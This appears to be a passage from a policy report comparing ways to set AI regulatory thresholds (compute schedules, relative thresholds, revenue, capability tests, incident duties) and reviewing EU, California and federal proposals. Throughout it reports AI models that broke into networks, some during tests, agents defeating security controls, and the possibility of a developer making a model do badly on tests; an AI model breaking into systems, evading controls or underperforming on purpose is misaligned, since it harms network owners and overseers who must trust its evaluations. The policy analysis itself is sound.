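| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 | Uncertain |
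| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes |

Three of the ten harmless models are above the falling threshold, and two more might be. The threshold had fallen to about 10^25 by January 2026, when an early Claude Opus 4.6 carried out the first known break-in, so all eight models that broke in are above it. Between 62% and 73% of the models above the falling threshold were dangerous, compared with about half for a fixed threshold of 10^25. The falling threshold also includes Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which a fixed threshold of 10^26 may have missed.

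Part of this success is luck. All the known intruders date from 2026, when the threshold was lowest, so any rule that gets stricter over time will look good on this record. The schedule also missed DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the efficient model that easily outscored Llama 3.1 405B, because it used only 3.8 × 10^24 operations in September 2025, when the threshold was still 1.4 × 10^25.

The bigger problem is who the rule reaches later. Suppose that a run of 10^26 operations cost $70 million at the start, which is Heim and Koessler's estimate, and that the price of computation halves every 24 months. The cost of a run exactly at the threshold then halves every

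1 / (1/8 + 1/24) = 6 months

| Date | Threshold | Cost of a run at the threshold | Models known by mid-2025 that exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10^26 | $70 million | 2 |
| January 2026 | 10^25 | $3 million | 33 |
| December 2026 | 4 × 10^24 | $1 million | About 50 |
| April 2028 | 10^24 | $150,000 | About 100 |
| June 2030 | 10^23 | $7,000 | At least 324 |

The counts in the last column come from Epoch AI for 10^26, 10^25 and 10^23, and are interpolated for values in between. They exclude every model released since mid-2025, so the real numbers would be higher.

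At its current level, the falling threshold would add about 18 of those models to the 33 above 10^25. Some of the 18 come from large companies such as Alibaba, so the threshold would reach fewer than 18 additional small developers in that sample. By June 2030 it would add about 290 models, which would come from nearly 100 developers if each had trained three. A student with $7,000 could also train a model above the threshold by then.

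These numbers depend heavily on the halving time. With a five-month halving time, the December 2026 threshold would be 6 × 10^23, and about 130 of the mid-2025 models would exceed it. With 14 months, it would be 1.6 × 10^25, and about 19 would. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* uses 16 months, which would put the threshold at 2 × 10^25. A legislature that wrote a schedule into law would have to pick a halving time, and researchers are far from agreeing on one.

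Two additions would make the schedule more workable. A floor, perhaps at 10^25, would stop the threshold from falling far enough to cover students and small start-ups. The law should also apply to each model the threshold in force when it was released. Otherwise Qwen-2.5 72B, though unchanged, would have become a regulated model in April 2026, 19 months after its release.

Compliance with a falling threshold is no easier to check than compliance with a fixed one. Developers would still report their own totals, though cloud companies could confirm them. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, SB 1047 would have placed duties on those companies as well as on developers. A falling threshold also gives developers a new reason to dispute when a model was finished, since a date a few months earlier could keep the model under the threshold.

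### A fraction of the largest run

A relative threshold covers every model trained with at least a set fraction, such as a tenth, of the compute used in the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that about 14 to 16 models a year would meet that test from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. A fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover a growing number of models each year, reaching a total of 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. A regulator with a fixed staff would find the relative threshold much easier to plan for.

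This rule does poorly in the back-test, however. A tenth of the largest known run was 2 × 10^24 after GPT-4, 5 × 10^24 after Gemini Ultra and 4.6 × 10^25 after Grok-3. On the central estimates, the rule catches eight of the ten harmless models, all except DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It could have caught anywhere from one to all eight of the intruders, depending on their secret totals and the size of the largest run at the time. If the largest runs are now around 10^27, as David Sacks says, the threshold would be back at 10^26, where it may miss Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

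This happens because the threshold rises with the leader's spending while better algorithms reduce the compute a dangerous model needs. The rule is sensible for finding models near the frontier, which the EU's relative definition treats as dangerous, but poor for finding every model that can break into a network.

A threshold tied to the largest training run is also hard to apply. A developer can't be sure before training whether its model will be covered, because a rival might finish a much larger one first. Grok-3 raised the threshold about ninefold on the day it came out. A wealthy company could exempt most of its competitors by training a huge model, even a mediocre one. The leading company may be the only one that knows how large the largest run was, so the regulator would need confidential figures from every developer.

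### Effective compute

Here the law multiplies a model's training compute by an efficiency factor and compares the result with a fixed number.

If every developer gets the same factor, this is the falling schedule in another form, with the same back-test result and the same problems.

The rule changes only if each developer gets its own factor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2.22 on the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built, and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. At their average k of 0.168, the 0.13-point difference means that Claude had about 2.2 times as much effective compute (e^(0.13/0.168)), although it probably used no more than about half as many operations. Comparing the two models by effective compute is fairer, but the ratio ranges from about 1.8 to 3.7 when k is taken from different Llama generations.

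The calculation also estimates effective compute from test scores. The law might as well use the scores directly, since converting them into operations adds error and makes the result look more precise than it is. Anthropic tried to express its safety buffer in effective compute and later acknowledged that it couldn't do so with confidence.

Only the developer knows its own algorithms well enough to calculate the factor directly, and it could lower the factor by making its model do badly on the chosen tests. The burden would fall on efficient developers, including small ones.

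### Revenue and research spending

A developer threshold applies to any AI company whose revenue or research budget exceeds a set amount. Tax authorities and auditors can check these figures, and a company knows last year's revenue before it starts training.

California used revenue to spare start-ups. A July 2025 Assembly committee analysis added a $100 million revenue condition to SB 53, and lawmakers later raised it to $500 million. The $500 million condition alone would have covered all eight intruding models, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all earn far more. But it would also have covered every minor model those companies trained.

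*The California Report* advises against thresholds based on general measures of company size. It cites DeepSeek as a small company with an influential model, and notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI can look small if a law counts employees. A size rule can also cover a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI.

Research spending is a more relevant measure. According to Reason Foundation, Michigan's House Bill 4668 covers any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, with no compute threshold. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $5 million bought about 7 × 10^24 operations. Two years later it would buy about 1.4 × 10^25, so the effective compute threshold rises as chips get cheaper. This rule would very probably have covered all eight intruders, along with up to nine of the ten harmless models.

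A company could avoid a revenue threshold by putting its research into a separate firm, so SB 53 adds up the revenue of all affiliates. A spending threshold is easier to dodge through accounting, for instance by recording research as product development.

### Capability tests with compute as a first filter

A two-stage rule requires independent tests of every model above a fairly low compute threshold, and applies heavy duties only to models that show a dangerous ability.

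A filter at 10^25 would have sent all eight intruders to the testers, along with seven to nine of the harmless models. Which of them then faced heavy duties would depend on the test. UK government testers had already found that Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could take over a simulated company network. The two internal research models had roughly similar ability, so they would probably have managed it too. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 used fairly basic methods, so a test of attacks on well-defended networks might have cleared them. A reasonable estimate is that four to eight of the intruders would have faced heavy duties and, as far as anyone knows, none of the ten older models would have.

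Many of the break-ins took place during tests like these. A law that requires more testing but doesn't require the tests to be secure could cause the incidents it is meant to prevent.

The developer should not be the only one to choose and grade the test. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest using a broad measure such as Epoch AI's capability index, with some questions kept private so that companies can't train for the test. They also want outside evaluators to have access to internal models. They aim to slow AI development, which goes further than most threshold laws, but the same precautions would help any testing regime.

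Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit risk itself, for example by requiring each company to keep its chance of causing an existential catastrophe below 1% per month, with outside assessors checking. They concede that such assessments are subjective and that an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them. METR couldn't confidently rule out misalignment even after a detailed review of one company, so a legal limit of 1% would require much better evidence than assessors now have.

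Small developers above the filter would have to pay for tests or wait for a public body to run them, but this would burden them much less than a full safety programme.

### Duties after an incident

An incident rule applies to models of any size. If a model does something on a specified list, the developer must report it and may also have to stop and repair the system.

An incident-based threshold would have caught all eight models that broke in and none of the ten harmless ones, because the back-test uses those same break-ins to define which models were dangerous. It is also the only option here that would cover the tiny, specialized models Governor Newsom worried about without burdening every other small developer, but it gives no warning before the first incident.

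Incident reporting also depends on somebody noticing the incident, and Anthropic's first search missed the January 2026 break-in. A company that doesn't look will have fewer incidents to report. *The California Report* notes that people fail to report even when the law requires it, as with bad reactions to vaccines. It suggests legal protection for those who report, along with voluntary reports from users. Victims can also provide an independent check, as Hugging Face did.

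Defining what must be reported is the hardest part. *The California Report* recommended starting with a narrow list of harms, so that trivial reports would not obscure serious ones, and letting the agency widen the list as it learned more. SB 53 started with a narrow definition, and according to the state, the Hugging Face attack did not have to be reported.

### The options compared

| Rule | Intruders caught (of 8) | Harmless models caught (of 10) |
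|---|---|---|
| Fixed 10^26 | 1–6 | 1–3 |
| Fixed 10^25 | 8 | 7–9 |
| 10^26, halving every eight months | 8 | 3–5 |
| Effective compute, same factor for everyone | 8 | 3–5 |
| A tenth of the largest run | 1–8 | About 8 |
| Revenue above $500 million | 8 | At least 3 |
| Spending, as in Michigan's bill | Probably 8 | Up to 9 |
| Tests for models above 10^25 | 4–8 | None, after testing 7–9 |
| Duties after an incident | 8, but only afterwards | None |

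No single rule does everything well, but three together can make up for one another's weaknesses. A compute threshold gives early notice, tests separate dangerous models from merely large ones, and incident reporting reveals dangers that both missed. The compute threshold can reasonably fall on a schedule to a set minimum, provided that an agency can correct the schedule.

The table can't show how well any rule handles dangerous models below 10^25, because the record contains no confirmed cases. All eight intruders also come from four rich companies, which makes the revenue and spending rules in particular look better than they should.

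### What became of the update clauses

Most drafters knew their numerical thresholds would become outdated, and several laws include a way to change them. No threshold has yet changed under these clauses.

The European Commission has the strongest power of this kind, because Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets it change the threshold without a new law. The text current to 27 July 2026 still kept the original threshold of 10^25, more than two and a half years after negotiators settled the Act. The Commission's research centre has published an outside study on the question, *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025).

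Leaving the threshold at 10^25 may have been the right decision. In the back-test it caught every model it was meant to catch, and the Commission can exempt individual models that turn out to be ordinary. But only a published review would show whether officials reviewed the number and chose to keep it, or whether nobody acted.

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have given California a stronger power to update its threshold. According to LegiPlex, a legislative database, the bill would have required a state agency to issue regulations every year updating the definition of a covered model, subject to a board's approval. A California Assembly analysis described the fixed $100 million cost condition as a safeguard for small companies.

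SB 53 has a weaker procedure, because the legislature is free to ignore the yearly recommendations on the law's definitions from the California Department of Technology. In making them, the department must take five things into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal law, aligning with any federal definition that suits the purposes of SB 53
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
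- whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to them
- how simple it is to work out who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

The criteria about timing and simplicity favor compute over capability tests, because test results arrive late and are often hard to interpret. None of the five criteria covers how well the current threshold has worked. The department must consider "recent evidence", so it could include a score of the threshold's past performance, but the law doesn't require one.

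The timing was also unlucky, because the department stopped accepting public comments on 1 June 2026, six weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Commenters therefore couldn't discuss the most important event in the record, though the department can still discuss it.

Newsom started a second, faster review in September. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that defeated security controls and "apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons". The resulting recommendations, which the Governor of California published on 18 November, go well beyond changing a numerical threshold. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an emergency shutdown and limit recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor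 without human input.

The main recommendations do not include a new compute threshold. Applying the baseline standards to every AI company would solve the problem of dangerous models falling below the threshold, but it could burden thousands of harmless developers unless the lowest tier of standards is very light. Legislators will probably still need some kind of filter to decide which companies need full testing.

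*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations. On 7 December, Attorney General Rob Bonta and state senator Josh Becker introduced a bill to limit the share of computing power that leading companies can devote to self-improving AI. The state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Becker said the bill would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest but did not name them. Because the rule depends on how laboratories compare with one another, it will need a clear way to measure which are fastest.

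### The dispute over a federal 10^25 threshold

Anthropic wants a federal safety law that would lower the American threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25. Its main evidence is Sam McCandlish's disclosure that most of the company's 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. If that is right, the current threshold excludes some of the best models in the world.

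The Hugging Face attack is a weaker argument for the change, because SB 53's definition of an incident would probably have excluded it at either threshold.

David Sacks objects that the new threshold is about 100 times below leading models. According to EconoTimes, he argues that it would apply rules meant for advanced AI to developers of much less capable systems. A large company can absorb the fixed costs of safety rules more easily than a start-up can, so the law could protect the companies it is supposed to restrain.

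He has a point about cost. Under the assumptions used for the falling threshold, a training run of 10^25 operations now costs about $2.4 million, which a start-up could easily afford. On Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, the lower threshold would cover about 53 more models by the end of 2026.

But so far, most companies with models in that range have not been small. On the central estimates, five of the ten older models fall between the two thresholds, and they came from Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Inflection-2, from a start-up, is almost exactly at 10^25. Epoch AI searched hardest among large companies, so this sample may miss some start-ups. A revenue condition like California's would remove most of the remaining burden on small developers. It would also exempt a start-up with a dangerous model, so the law should still require such a company to notify the government and allow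 testing.

Safety advocates have the opposite complaint. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The advocates mostly object to how much the government would have to prove before it could act, as Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a catastrophic risk. The court would give no special weight to the department or to independent evaluators, and it would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the bill doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

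A bar that high would make the exact compute threshold matter much less. A model could be well above 10^25, fail an outside evaluation and still stay on the market while the case went through court.

The draft also has the weaknesses of a fixed numerical threshold. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The Commerce Department would never be able to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. Because the bill would override state laws such as SB 53, only Congress could fix a mistake in it. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has said the company will revise the language on state laws and suggested that later proposals will address some of the other complaints.

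The rival FRONTIER Act also requires outside evaluators but sets standards for them. Hashim and colleagues report that a revised version from November sets a federal floor for AI legislation and adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk.

Even a law based only on capability needs a way to select models for testing. Some critics would drop compute altogether and regulate what models can do, and the record partly supports them. Compute ranked the leading models of 2025 only slightly better than chance, and nobody has shown that more compute makes a model more reckless. But Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends compute thresholds as the best tool available for reducing the burden of AI regulation, which is the most convincing argument for keeping one. Without this filter, Congress would have to test hundreds of harmless models or let companies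 decide which of their own models were dangerous enough to test.

### A checklist for drafters

Every item here responds to a failure in the record since 2023.

- **Write down the prediction.** State which dangers the threshold should catch and whether "dangerous" means close to the frontier or able to do a particular thing. The 10^25 threshold scored well on GPT-4 under one definition and badly under the other.
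- **Say exactly what counts as training compute.** Cover artificial data, attempts during reinforcement learning, and models built from earlier ones. Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models is hard to use because nobody outside knows everything it counted.
- **Collect the figures.** Require developers to give the regulator a total for every large run, in confidence if necessary. No company has published one for any of the eight intruders, so the hit rate of the 10^26 threshold could be anything from 13% to 75%.
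- **Let an agency change the number, and make it explain its decision every year.** Under SB 53 only a new law can change the threshold. In Europe the Commission has the power, but the number hasn't moved.
- **Start the duties before release.** Many of the break-ins happened during tests, and two of the eight models were never meant for the public.
- **Define incidents by what the model did.** A model that takes over another company's servers should trigger a report even if nobody dies.
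- **Keep evaluators independent and fix the wording of a capability test before testing begins.** Companies have repeatedly rewritten their own thresholds as their models approached them.
- **Keep the duties light where the evidence is weak.** SB 1047 attached audits and a release ban to a law whose coverage depended on compute and cost, and the governor vetoed it partly for that reason.
- **Test some models below the threshold every year.** Hardly anyone looks there now, so a clean record for small models may only mean that nobody checked.
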